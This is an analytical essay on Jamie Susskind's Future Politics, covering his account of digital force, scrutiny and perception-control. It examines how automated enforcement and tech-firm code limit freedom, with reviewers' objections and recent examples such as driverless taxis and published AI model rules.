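# Jamie Susskind on freedom, the state and tech firms in Future Politics

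## The account of digital power behind Susskind's view of freedom

*Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* (Oxford University Press, 2018) is a work of political theory by Jamie Susskind, a British barrister who studied history and politics at Oxford and held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Its thesis is that those who control the most powerful digital systems, chiefly states and large tech firms, will increasingly set the limits of everyone else's freedom. Susskind (2018) discusses freedom in the third of the book's six parts, "Future Liberty", which has two chapters, "Freedom and the Supercharged State" and "Freedom and the Tech Firm" (pp. 163–210). A supercharged state is one that digital systems have made much more able to enforce law and watch its citizens. Both chapters build on premises from the earlier parts, which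 cover technology and power. The later parts cover democracy, justice and the future of politics.

Susskind defines politics broadly, as the way human beings order and bind their collective life. In the Carnegie Council interview *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he explained that a definition confined to parliaments and legislatures would miss new forms of power that affect freedom just as deeply. Under his definition, a search engine can be a political institution rather than only a business, and people can ask of it what they have long asked of governments.

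### The digital lifeworld

Susskind sets his argument in what he calls the "digital lifeworld", a future in which capable, data-gathering digital systems are part of everyday surroundings. The word "lifeworld" comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Varghese (2026) explains in a review of *Future Politics* that Husserl used it for the everyday world as people live in it before they reflect on it. Susskind expects three trends to bring about the digital version.

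One is increasingly capable systems, meaning machines that do things people once thought needed human creativity or judgement, such as lip-reading, transcribing conversation or reading emotions. Susskind's favourite example is the board game Go, which many had thought too complex for a computer to master. In a conference talk, summarised in the organisers' notes, NEXT's *Jamie Susskind* (2019), he recalled that the program AlphaGo Zero won a hundred games in a row against an earlier version that had beaten Go masters. By his count, it took eighteen months to get from "impossible" to "we will never beat these machines".

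The second trend is increasingly integrated technology. Computers once filled a room, and most people now use them through a glass screen. Susskind expects them to spread into buildings, appliances, furniture, clothes and even bodies, until the distinction between online and offline loses most of its meaning.

The third is an increasingly quantified society, in which devices record more and more of what people do as data. In the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, an article that draws on the book, Susskind estimates that people now produce roughly as much data in two hours as in all of history before 2003. E-International Relations' *Review* quotes another figure from the book (p. 61): at least 40 zettabytes in the world by 2020, or more than three million books for every living person. These totals reveal little about any one person, and the argument depends more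 on what the data record: where people go, what they buy, whom they know and how they feel. It also depends on the fact that earlier generations forgot nearly all of this as soon as it happened.

Each trend makes the other two matter more. A clever system with no data about a person has little to work with, and a system confined to a desktop can do little to someone who walks away from the desk. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact, in *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), that the book tries to look about ten years ahead, so most of what it describes should be visible by now or soon. The reviewer for E-International Relations objects to thinking of the future as already taking shape and pulling the present towards it. The reviewer argues that this way of thinking overlooks older economic and political conflicts, which will help to decide what people do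 with the machines. The objection is fair, but it applies more to Susskind's forecasts than to the analysis of power that he builds on them.

### Force, scrutiny and perception-control

Susskind divides the power of digital technology into three forms. He starts from code, the software instructions that determine what a digital system lets people do.

Susskind uses *force* to mean power that removes an option altogether. When Barack Obama gave Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, a set of classic films on DVD, Brown could not play them at home because the discs were coded for another region. This required no threat, and no one needed to know he had tried to play them. Susskind gave Samantha Borek of the news site Truthout a more everyday example, that a tweet over the character limit does not send (Borek, *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*). Ordinary law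 mostly works by coercion, which leaves people able to disobey but threatens them with a penalty if they do. Reader (2020), in *Review of ‘Future Politics’*, quotes the book's prediction that power "will increasingly lie in force rather than coercion" (p. 105), as states and firms write "self-enforcing laws", rules that nobody can break, into everyday objects such as cars.

*Scrutiny* is power that comes from gathering, keeping and analysing information about people. Boston Review's *Future Politics* gives the example of a smart fridge that monitors what its owner eats and shames the owner out of late-night snacks. The fridge stays unlocked, so the owner could still take the snack. Susskind distinguishes two ways scrutiny affects people. People who know they are being watched discipline themselves, whatever the watcher does with the information. Whoever holds the information can also influence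 them more easily, with what Susskind calls "tailor-made carrots and sticks". The book adds four features that distinguish digital scrutiny from the older kind (p. 127). It is intimate and imperishable, and it lets others predict what a person will do and rate that person.

*Perception-control* is power over what people see and know of the world. Search engines and news feeds are everyday examples, since their makers decide which items appear first and which are left out. Susskind compares this with running a meeting, where the surest way to stop a change is to keep it off the agenda.

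The three forms affect freedom differently. Under force, a person wants to do something and cannot. Under scrutiny, the person still can, but faces embarrassment or a worse rating for it. Under perception-control, an option may be open and carry little penalty, but the person never thinks of taking it. So if we test for freedom only by checking whether options are blocked, we will count the locked DVD as a loss of freedom, but probably not the fridge and certainly not the news feed.

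### Why the power should concentrate

Susskind predicts from this account that whoever controls these three kinds of technology will have a great deal of power, and that everyone else will have correspondingly little. He expects power to "grow more concentrated in the hands of the state and large tech companies" over the years (p. 89, quoted in Varghese). Susskind calls this a contention, and it needs support, because many people in the 1990s expected the internet, a network without a centre, to scatter power.

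Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that the economic system into which the internet was born turned it into a means of further concentrating power in the hands of governments, big tech firms and owners of hardware who already held strong positions in the network. He gave Borek a more specific mechanism, network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so the largest tends to become a monopoly, and the market then does little to discipline it. The state can also gain power by taking over technologies that private firms developed, or by writing its own laws into them.

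Susskind does not think this concentration is inevitable. His forecast assumes that present economic arrangements continue. He told the same interviewers that a community determined to have decentralised government could find technologies to suit it, and he mentioned blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party has to run.

Boston Review's reviewer argues that much of what looks like the power of technology is really a business model. Gig-work platforms underpay their workers because it is profitable, not because the software requires it, and YouTube's autoplay steers viewers towards extremist videos because attention sells advertising. Susskind could accept nearly all of this, since he also blames the economic system. The disagreement is about remedies. If the problem lies in how firms make money, ordinary economic regulation may solve much of it, but Susskind thinks antitrust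 law (the law against monopolies) falls short because it deals with markets rather than forms of power.

### Code as law

The idea that software can govern people the way law does comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) treated law as one of four constraints on behaviour. The second is social norms, which keep an audience sitting quietly through a lecture. The third is the market, which limits what people can buy by setting prices. The fourth is architecture, which is the physical make-up of a place or, in cyberspace, code. In a short essay for Harvard Magazine, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig added that every age has its own threat to liberty. The American founders feared a strong federal government, John Stuart Mill feared the pressure of social norms, and many progressives of the twentieth century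 worried about the market. Lessig thought that people overlook code as the regulator of cyberspace because they are used to treating liberty as freedom from government.

Susskind's chapters on power draw on this work, as the writer Jamie Bartlett points out in the Catholic Herald's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*. They borrow its image of two doors, one with a sign that reads "do not enter" and the other with a lock. Someone who meets the sign can obey it, ignore it and take the consequences, or decide that today there is a good enough reason to go in, but the lock leaves them no choice. Most law has been like the sign, while code is like the lock.

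In the Berggruen Institute article, Susskind makes two additions to Lessig. The first is that code now operates outside cyberspace. When Lessig wrote, a person could escape a website's rules by switching off the computer. Such rules are much harder to escape once they govern a car or a front door. The second is that code now adapts. The architecture Lessig described was fixed, whereas newer systems can change a rule with the circumstances or the person. For example, a speed limit might depend on the hour, the weather, the traffic and who is in the car. Susskind calls these rules adaptive laws. The image of the door fits them less well, since a lock that opens for one visitor but not the next is more like a doorman following instructions that the visitor may have no way of finding out.

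Some people do get around coded rules. Susskind himself writes that such rules are "usually" unbreakable constraints, and that anti-copying software has made certain breaches of copyright "almost" impossible. But getting around them takes skill that most people lack, so even imperfect coded rules can bind nearly everybody.

### Three ideas of liberty

Whether any of this takes freedom away depends on what freedom is, and political philosophers have three main answers. Isaiah Berlin made the first two famous. *Negative liberty* is the absence of interference, so people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want. *Positive liberty* is self-mastery, which means directing one's own life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Ian Carter and Ilkin Huseynli distinguish the two by whether they concern obstacles outside a person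 or factors within. A compulsive gambler whom nobody restrains has plenty of negative liberty but little positive liberty.

The third idea, *republican freedom* (unrelated to the American party), is the absence of domination. To be dominated is to be subject to another's arbitrary, unaccountable power, even if the other uses that power kindly or not at all. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Prospect's *Book review* of Pettit's *Just Freedom* retells the case, Nora's husband Torvald denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices, so she is free in the negative sense. Pettit thinks she is still not free, because Torvald has power over her.

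A social network might never have deleted a lawful post but still be able to delete any post tomorrow, for any reason or none. Its users suffer no interference, but they are in Nora's position. Susskind sides with the republicans and calls his view digital republicanism. In a 2023 interview with the podcast Democracy Paradox, *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, he located the problem in "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk" rather than in Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk themselves.

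Varghese goes further and reads Susskind as arguing, against Berlin, that neither negative nor positive liberty is adequate to the digital world. On this reading, negative liberty fails because systems can narrow a person's choices even when no human is directly coercing them, and positive liberty fails because self-realisation means little once digital prompts have shaped the self. This is best taken as Varghese's interpretation, because the passage he quotes in support (pp. 22–3) is about how potent the new instruments of power will be and does not mention Berlin's distinction.

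The account is also uneven as an argument. A defender of negative liberty can reply that people wrote the region code on Brown's DVDs, and that a lock is one of the plainest cases of interference. So force gives no reason to abandon negative liberty, Berlin's first concept. Perception-control gives a better reason, because someone meets no obstacle when things are left out of their news feed without their knowledge. The clearest case for the republican idea of freedom is power that its holder has not yet used.

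### What technology adds to freedom

Susskind thinks digital technology can increase freedom as well as reduce it. He told the Centre for Public Impact that machines can help blind people see, deaf people hear, and everybody else organise their lives and find new ways of creating, dating, learning and exploring the world beyond home. He suggested to the Carnegie Council software that explains current political issues and makes people aware of more options, which would be a good use of perception-control.

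These are large gains on any of the three accounts, and for a disabled person they may outweigh all the drawbacks. But Susskind cautions that people who enjoy them will "always" be subject to the rules of those who control the technology. Someone who finds their way around a city with a device that describes the street can move more freely than before, and now also relies on its maker, who can change the device or withdraw it.

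### People in control of machines

Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind* quotes Susskind as saying he "deliberately avoided" giving many of the book's pages to all-powerful AI systems that might destroy the world. He does not call this scenario impossible, but says that plenty of others have written about it and that it can hide more immediate problems. He told the Carnegie Council that AI overlords might come in due course, but that an important period will come first, in which technologies are still "under the control of specific humans".

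In the Berggruen Institute article he also assumed, out of prudence, that AI would keep developing as separate systems for narrow tasks, and he thought general intelligence was not even close. General-purpose models have since made that assumption out of date. Most of his argument still holds, because force, scrutiny and perception-control work just as well through one general system as through many narrow ones, as long as someone controls it.

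That last condition matters a good deal, and Susskind is not quite consistent about it. His list of what is new about force includes "autonomous digital systems without human oversight and control", which is hard to reconcile with a period in which particular people control the machines. He replies in the Carnegie Council interview that owners and operators remain ultimately in control of their algorithms even when they do not understand how they work. This is a claim about responsibility more than about engineering, since somebody chose to use the system and could have chosen otherwise.

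## How digital systems could enlarge state enforcement and surveillance

The state makes rules for everyone, but it enforces most of them inconsistently. Police officers cannot watch every road, prosecutors have to choose among cases, and many people who commit small offences go unpunished. Susskind's "supercharged state" would use digital systems to enforce its rules far more consistently, and he thinks people would lose some freedom as a result.

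### From recording behaviour to preventing it

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. People used to have to notice an offence, work out who did it and whether they were guilty, and impose the penalty. Now a red-light camera can photograph a car, a computer can find the owner's address from the number plate, and a printer can produce the fine.

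Digital systems expand surveillance first by recording more. Hartzog and colleagues cite K5, a security robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated cost of $6.25 an hour. At that price, the police can scan every car and keep a record of it, without needing a reason to choose one over another.

Such records are of little use until someone analyses them. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, reports that officers often switch off number-plate readers because the devices produce more alerts than they can follow up. So a police force that automates surveillance soon has a reason to automate the analysis, and then the penalties.

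Software can also be used to predict crime. Reader worries about algorithms that predict who is likely to be involved, and about how deterministic this could become. Someone wrongly accused of a burglary may have an alibi, but a prediction is much harder to answer because there is no act to deny.

With self-enforcing law, the state no longer has to catch offenders. Custers gives the example of drones whose software prevents them from flying near an airport. Jamie Bartlett, in the Catholic Herald, imagines a digital currency that taxes self-employed people as they earn. Custers calls this kind of control "technoregulation" and distinguishes it from surveillance, after which someone still has to prove that an offence took place. Technoregulation needs no such evidence because it prevents the offence.

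Adaptive law adds the power to vary the rule. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) describe a similar idea, which the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call a "microdirective". A microdirective is an instruction for one person in one situation, such as how fast to drive to work this morning. It is adaptive but not self-enforcing, because the driver could ignore it. The system would log the breach, however, and prosecutors could use the log as evidence.

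Penney and Schneier fear that nobody could read so many personal instructions, let alone check that they treat people equally. Drivers can see that a 30 mph sign applies to everyone on the road, but a driver with a personal limit of 28 mph could not easily find out that the neighbours have a limit of 35.

### The price of speeding

Invented figures for speeding can illustrate the difference between scrutiny and force. Suppose the fine is £100 and a driver who speeds has a 2% chance of getting one. The average cost of speeding is then 0.02 × £100, or £2 a trip. Scrutiny by cameras that catch every speeding driver would raise that average to £100. Software that holds the car to the limit uses force, so the driver cannot speed, however much they are willing to pay.

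Three drivers might want to speed. One enjoys it and would pay £5 to do it, another is late for a job interview and would pay £60, and a parent with a badly injured child in the back would pay thousands. When policing is patchy, all three speed. When detection is certain, only the parent does, and if the car's software enforces the limit, none of them can.

So scrutiny can make speeding fifty times as expensive and still let the driver decide whether to speed, whereas force removes that choice. The parent can also contest the fine afterwards, and Hartzog and colleagues note that the law excuses many offences that were necessary to prevent a greater harm. A parent whose car would not go faster arrives late at the hospital and has no fine to contest.

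Lower penalties could soften the effect of perfect detection. A £100 fine may be reasonable when one speeding driver in fifty receives it. If all fifty do, a £2 fine keeps the average fine per speeding driver the same. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators probably wrote many existing laws assuming that enforcement would take effort, so the penalties may be far too harsh when enforcement becomes easy.

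They also describe an earlier experiment of theirs, in which a system that sampled a car's speed continuously could have given a typical driver more than 500 tickets on a one-hour commute. At £100 each, the fines would total over £50,000, and even at £2 each they would total over £1,000. Someone has to decide whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or a hundred, a question that hardly arose when a police officer took one reading with a radar gun.

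Lower fines would restore much of what drivers lose when punishment is certain, though the state would still have a record of every journey. If code enforces the limit, there is no fine to lower, so the state could only relax the limit itself.

### What people lose when they cannot break a rule

Susskind counts the coded speed limit as a loss of liberty even though nobody has a legal right to speed. In the book, he calls the territory of small, unpunished offences a "precious hinterland of naughtiness" (quoted in Rogan, 2019, *How to survive in a world run by machines*). The ability to break a rule matters for more than mischief, though his phrase makes losing it sound trivial.

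Emergencies are the clearest case. Engineers could write exceptions into the code, and adaptive law seems well suited to this. Custers suggests that a self-learning system could discover that a speeding driver is on the way to a hospital. But it would need to know where the car is going, and perhaps who is in it and why. Drivers would have to accept more scrutiny to escape some of the force. They would still depend on the system to recognise their emergency, and some emergencies will be unlike anything in its data.

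Engineers also have to settle questions that the law leaves open. Rogan takes the case of a child who strays in front of an automated car, which can either keep going or swerve into oncoming traffic and perhaps kill several people. Reasonable people disagree about what it should do. At present the driver chooses, but engineers choose months in advance for an automated car. It is doubtful that anyone exercises much freedom in half a second of panic, and engineers may well decide better when they can do so calmly, but the driver no longer makes the decision.

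Another argument is about moral character. Bartlett takes from the book the idea that people who can never do anything bad can never choose to do good. Hartzog and colleagues similarly argue that if nobody can disobey the law, nobody is abiding by it. This is true of each coded rule, but one such rule does little harm, since a driver who cannot speed can still be generous or cruel. The argument gains strength only as coded rules spread through most of life, as Susskind expects them to.

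People have also changed laws by breaking them. Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and ask readers to imagine a state that could prevent such disobedience altogether. Custers uses the example of apartheid South Africa, where both the laws and the procedures for repealing them were unjust. In such a place, people who suffer under a law often have to disobey it before anyone will negotiate with them. Rosa Parks broke a segregation law by staying in her seat on a bus, which she could not have done if the doors had opened only for white passengers.

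Susskind expects civil disobedience against a supercharged state to take the form of hacking. Richard Coughlin, reviewing *Future Politics* for E-International Relations, explains that hackers would need norms about when they may break into a system, or their disobedience would become mere crime.

Hacking is a poor substitute in some ways. Few people can rewrite a car's software, whereas almost anyone can sit in a forbidden seat. Bystanders at a sit-in can see who is protesting and how the police treat them, but a hack may go unnoticed or look like a fault. Tampering with the system may also be a separate offence, however unjust the rule inside it. Hartzog and colleagues point out that American copyright law already bans people from getting round many digital locks.

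### How strictly the state should enforce its laws

Susskind often uses the example of a speeding car, but the freedom to speed may be the one people should miss least. Speeding drivers take every freedom from the people they kill, who never agreed to the risk. The legal scholar Michael Rich, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, thinks drunk driving is the easiest crime to make impossible with technology. He lists speeding and running red lights as other candidates, although he expects even the simplest cases to raise complicated constitutional and policy problems.

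Stricter enforcement could also be fairer, because the discretion that lets an officer wave on the parent with the injured child also lets the officer stop drivers because of their race. Hartzog and colleagues favour imperfect enforcement, but they concede this point and cite Elizabeth Joh, another legal scholar. Joh notes that traffic stops are often a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. Cameras that treated every speeding car alike, or cars that could not speed, would deprive the police of that pretext.

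Hartzog and colleagues therefore want to keep some inefficiency and choose where. They argue that when a police force automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve human judgement at another. One of their examples is a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked the 40 or so cases that a camera company sent each morning and rejected about 20% of them. The example is a good argument for having someone check, but the officer mostly rejected cases because of poor photographs, blocked views or cars that were only just over the line, so better cameras would leave him fewer to reject. He was giving drivers the benefit of the doubt about what they had done, which is different from excusing a driver who had clearly broken the law for a good reason.

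Custers also argues for tolerating some disobedience because it helps lawmakers see when a rule is out of date. He compares legal systems with species, which need genetic variation to adapt. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many have since repealed them. If software had blocked every blasphemous sentence, prosecutors would have had no cases to ignore, and the laws might have lasted longer.

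Custers admits that the comparison has limits. Evolution favours whatever fits its surroundings, which need not be good, and most departures from a rule are no more useful than most mutations. The blasphemy example also depends as much on officials' restraint as on blasphemers' courage. Custers denies that citizens have a right to break the law, calling the idea an oxymoron, and instead proposes that police officers and judges should be free not to enforce a rule, provided they explain why.

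These remedies work better for scrutiny than for force. A fine passes through several stages, and a legislature can require a person to be involved in one of them. A speed limit coded into a car works instantly, so there is no alert for an officer to check and no case for a judge to dismiss. The only room left for discretion is an override in the car, which would turn force back into scrutiny by letting the driver speed but requiring them to justify it later.

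The case for perfect enforcement also varies from law to law. It is strong for speed limits, which protect other people and which few drivers break on principle. It is much weaker for laws on speech and protest, because people who break these laws may be trying to correct them. Unfortunately, some of the same equipment can be used to enforce both, since cameras that read the number plates of speeding cars can also record who drove to a demonstration.

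### Whether the threat is new

Susskind calls these dangers to liberty "unprecedented", but Rogan disagrees. Friedrich Nietzsche and Max Weber lamented the rise of rationalisation and bureaucracy more than a century ago. Rogan thinks a car whose programmers have decided to let one child die rather than several adults is the sort of thing Weber abhorred. If he is right, political theorists may not need new concepts to think about such a car.

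Susskind partly agrees. In his Berggruen Institute article, he quotes Weber's description of bureaucracy as a "precision instrument" and predicts that digital systems will eventually replace it because they do the same work better. He writes that many officials are unhelpful, and that he would rather receive a social security payment on time from a faceless system than late from a friendly but incompetent person. This suggests a continuation of what Weber described.

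The better reply to Rogan comes from Susskind's account of force. Weber's bureaucracy worked through people, so a clerk could lose a file, a constable could ignore an offence, and a citizen could refuse to comply and accept the punishment. A self-enforcing law does not need their cooperation. Neither do walls and locks, but they can enforce only very simple rules, such as "keep out". Software can apply much of the detail of a traffic code and can vary the rules from person to person, whereas Weber's officials were supposed to apply the same rule to everyone.

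This answers Rogan on the facts, because the state's ability to do without obedient people is largely new, even though its ambition is old. It doesn't entirely answer him on the theory, because Weber's account of bureaucracy and Lessig's locked door can explain the difference, and both were available long before Future Politics was published in 2018.

### British policing and automated cars in practice

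British plans for policing resemble the early steps of Susskind's sequence. In December 2025 Shabana Mahmood, speaking as Home Secretary at a Tony Blair Institute party, said that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Chris Bayliss reports in UnHerd (2026) that her "ultimate vision" for watching criminals drew on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate without the inmate knowing. Bayliss infers that the vision extends to the general public. Susskind's argument gives some reason to take this seriously, since a system that can pick out offenders in a crowd has to look at everyone in it.

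At the time, police chiefs were evaluating around 100 projects in which officers had tested AI. Sir Andy Marsh, who runs the College of Policing, expects the technology to give forces better data to spot likely crimes in advance. Bayliss, who opposes the plans, doubts that they will achieve much. The share of crimes that lead to a charge or summons has been falling. The government says the courts are so busy that it wants to cut back jury trials, so it is unclear who would deal with the extra suspects.

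A camera can raise the chance of detecting speeding to 100% while the chance of punishment stays low. The capacity to punish is much more limited for burglary, which needs detectives and a trial, than for speeding, where a computer can issue the fine. If that difference persists, speeding laws will be perfectly enforced long before burglary laws are.

Carmakers have not had to go as far as Susskind imagined. Since July 2024 the European Union has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or slows the car. Legislators chose to require that drivers be able to override the system and switch it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. A driver can therefore still speed in an emergency.

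Driverless taxis are a closer test. Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that a self-driving car would not speed or park illegally, and would pull over for the police. In 2024 San Francisco gave hundreds of parking tickets to driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. In September 2025 police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. The car did pull over, but the officers could not write a ticket because there was no driver.

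Susskind was wrong to expect that automated cars would always obey the law, because their software follows the company's version of the law, including any mistakes and compromises in it. He was closer to the truth about the people inside, because the choice between obeying the law and breaking it has passed from them to the company that programs the car. He told Truthout that such a car may stop for the police when its owner, if driving, would have been inclined not to. A passenger in a Waymo taxi cannot make it speed to a hospital or prevent it from making an illegal turn.

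## How tech firms set the limits of freedom through code

A Waymo taxi follows a company's version of rules that legislators made. Much everyday software also contains rules that companies wrote for their own purposes and that no legislator has considered. Susskind's second chapter on liberty, "Freedom and the Tech Firm", is about these companies, and he has developed the argument in later interviews and essays.

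### How a private decision becomes a rule

In a 2023 interview with Democracy Paradox, Susskind compared borrowing a library book with renting a film from Amazon. A library charges a fine for each day a book is late, so the borrower can choose to keep it another week and pay. Someone who rents a film from Amazon has no such choice, because the film disappears from the device when the rental period ends. Somebody at the company chose that period, and engineers wrote it into the software, which applies it to every customer without anyone at Amazon having to review individual cases.

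A company can take the same steps with a rule about anything people do through software, including things that matter much more than a rented film. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that people become "rule-takers" as they exercise more of their important freedoms through technology.

Susskind also compared code with law in the 2023 interview. Elected officials make laws by recognised procedures, and the public can watch the process and read the result. Companies write most code behind closed doors, and few outsiders could understand it if they saw it. Code and law also differ in purpose, since a company can adopt a rule simply because it is profitable. Susskind gives the example of an imagined vending machine that charges more for a Diet Coke on hot days.

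This comparison makes the law look a little better than it is. Few people read statutes, lobbyists help to write some of them, and many companies publish their terms of service. Susskind answers that almost nobody reads those terms, they are often too vague to explain what a user is accepting, and nobody can renegotiate them. He thinks asking for consent in this way entrenches the company's power, because the user seems to have agreed to whatever follows.

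Appeals also work differently. A defendant can argue with a judge, who has to give reasons. Susskind concedes that these may not be the judge's real reasons, but a lawyer can still attack them. A machine-learning system may reach its decision in a way nobody can put into words. Companies let users complain about some decisions, though usually to the company itself.

In his 2022 essay *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, Susskind recalls that Mark Zuckerberg decided in 2009 to let Facebook users vote on the platform's rules. When Facebook put new policies to a vote three years later, at least 667,000 people took part and 88% voted against. The company adopted them anyway, because the result was binding only if 30% of all users voted, which meant more than 300 million people. Facebook eventually stopped holding votes.

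Facebook had some excuse, since fewer than one user in a thousand had voted and those who did may not have been typical. But the company had set the threshold itself and could decide whether to hold another vote.

### Who decides what people can say online

Susskind's main example is online speech. He told Borek that its freedom now depends on decisions by the firms that host it. They decide what form a message may take, such as text, images or audio, and how long it may be. They control whom it can reach by limiting who can contact whom and by ranking some posts above others. They also prohibit speech they consider unacceptable.

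In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter stopped its users from posting links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. As Susskind described it in 2023, Twitter did not need to threaten anyone with a penalty, because a tweet containing the link would not send.

Twitter's staff could decide on their own to stop people from sharing the story, while a government would have needed a law or a court order, and American courts very rarely allow officials to block publication in advance. Twitter also made its own decision to drop the block, within days, after an outcry.

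During the block, anyone could still read the story on the Post's website, so people lost only one way of sharing it for a short time. A defender of Twitter could add that the company is also free to refuse to carry material it distrusts. The American constitution protects free speech against the government, not against private companies. If liberty means non-interference, the users' liberty conflicts here with the company's, and it isn't obvious that the users' should take priority.

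Susskind told Borek that engineers could design platforms to promote truth or civility, with some loss of free speech. He accepts that such trade-offs exist, but objects to leaving them to firms that mainly seek profit and whose engineers and executives may know nothing about the philosophy of free speech. This is a better argument than the claim that Twitter made the wrong decision, because it applies whatever Twitter decided.

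The block was also unusually easy to notice. If Twitter had allowed the link but ranked it so low that hardly anyone saw it, users would have thought they were speaking freely, and there might have been no outcry. Users can fight a ban on what they say more easily than a decision about who hears it, because they usually know about the ban.

### Whether users can leave

Susskind doesn't think the market is enough to regulate systems like Twitter, because network effects often produce monopolies. He is replying to the argument that people who dislike Twitter's rules can go elsewhere, and that the fear of losing them ought to keep the company reasonable.

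People may stay on a network whose rules they dislike because their friends are there. Suppose a hundred friends use one network, and each values contact with each of the others at £1 a month. A rival then opens with better rules, worth £20 a month to each of them. If they all moved together, each would be £20 a month better off. But anyone who moved alone would lose £99 a month to gain £20, so nobody goes first. The original network could make its rules considerably worse and still keep all hundred.

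In practice people can join a second network without leaving the first, and large networks have lost their users to newer ones. The argument also applies only to services that people use because others do. Someone who rents films from Amazon gains little from its other customers and can switch to a competitor at any time.

Susskind has other reasons to doubt that leaving is enough. E-International Relations reports his view that there is "no exit from the digital lifeworld", and someone who leaves one company's system will usually enter another with its own rules. People are also subject to software that somebody else chose. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that no person ever sees 72% of résumés. A job applicant rejected by a program was never its customer, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

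### Why Susskind thinks antitrust law falls short

In Future Politics, Susskind objects to antitrust law as a remedy for monopoly because "its regulatory domain is structured by reference to markets, not forms of power", a sentence that Boston Review quotes. Regulators usually begin by defining a market, then ask whether a firm dominates it and whether customers suffer, for instance through higher prices or worse products.

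Twitter made most of its money from advertising and had only a small share of that market. Yet its staff could decide which newspaper story politicians and journalists could share with one another just before an election. A company that sold all of a country's printer ink could overcharge everybody but have no influence over what they printed. Market power often accompanies the kind of power that worries Susskind, but a regulator who measures only market power can miss the other kind.

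In the book, Susskind wanted an alternative to antitrust law. By 2023 he wanted to widen antitrust law so that regulators could consider media diversity and the concentration of power as well as economic harm. He told Democracy Paradox that he didn't care whether people still called it antitrust.

A wider law would have its own dangers. Economists can estimate what a merger will do to prices, but nobody has a comparable measure of political power, so officials would have to rely more on their own judgement. A government could use that discretion against a platform whose users criticise it. Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that putting powerful technologies under state control carries risks, just as leaving them with private companies does. Anyone who shares his dislike of arbitrary power would also want tight limits on the regulator.

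### Whether competition policy could be enough

Rogan suspects that the old remedy might still work. He begins with Susskind's "data deal", in which people give companies such as Google and Facebook information about themselves in return for services. Rogan argues that if this information is valuable, users are many sellers facing very few buyers, who can hold down the price. Regulators have experience policing this kind of market power, known as monopsony, although they have not always succeeded. He adds that big tech firms buy out entrepreneurs who threaten them, which makes them look more like twentieth-century monopolists than people often suppose.

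If regulators took Rogan's advice and it worked, companies would have to compete for data, so they might offer users money, better services or more privacy. Users would also have more alternatives, which would weaken the hold that network effects give a company over them. Competition policy could therefore reduce some of the power Susskind is concerned about, even if regulators thought only about markets.

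Competition between tech firms would not remove all of their power over users. Each company would still write its rules in private and apply them automatically, and rivals can adopt the same rule. Gordon Brown's DVDs are an example, since many competing manufacturers built region codes into their DVD players. Buyers could choose among brands, but this seldom helped them play a disc from another region. Competition limits a company's power best when its rivals have a reason to offer different rules.

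### Whether tech firms are really civic actors

Clara Hendrickson objects in Boston Review that Susskind risks believing the companies' publicity. Susskind expects big tech firms to present themselves primarily as profit-seeking businesses, but Hendrickson points out that they often do the opposite. Zuckerberg has described Facebook as "more like a government than a traditional company", and Airbnb's head of policy has said that it is "democratizing capitalism". When New York City capped ride-hailing services, a Lyft executive complained that people would struggle to get a ride, particularly in communities of colour and the outer boroughs.

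Hendrickson blames business models for many of the harms and thinks this civic image has protected the companies from scrutiny. If people see a gig-work platform as a kind of safety net, they are less likely to ask how it treats its workers.

She is right about how they present themselves, and Susskind's later evidence supports her. His 2022 essay describes Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, in which Musk told regulators that free speech was a "societal imperative for a functioning democracy" and that Twitter was not serving it.

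Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that firms which take on a civic role should be transparent and accountable, as political bodies are supposed to be. He would treat Lyft's service to the public as a reason for more rules, not for the exemption from a public rule that Lyft wanted.

One of Hendrickson's own examples also counts against the idea that tech firms' power comes entirely from their business models. After President Trump restricted travel to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries in 2017, Google employees discussed changing the company's search functions to lead users to donation pages for pro-immigration groups. Hendrickson shares their politics but finds it troubling that one company and its employees have so much influence. The change would have had no obvious connection with profit. Even if a regulator reformed Google's entire advertising business, its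 staff could still alter what people find when they search.

Her objection is more persuasive when applied to particular harms. With YouTube's autoplay, for example, a government may do more good by changing the company's incentives than by declaring the company a political institution.

### The rules AI companies write for their models

AI companies now publish some of their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. Both appeared after the book and the 2023 interview, so comparing them with law extends Susskind's argument beyond what he said there.

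These documents are much more transparent than most code because they are public and written in ordinary language. They do less to address who decides, because the company writes the rules and can rewrite them. A user whose request the model refuses can rephrase it or try a competitor, but has no independent body to appeal to.

A published rule for a language model is also less reliable than a region code on a DVD, because developers train the model to behave as they want but its responses can still differ from what they intended. Someone who reads the rule can therefore learn what the company intends without knowing what the model will do.

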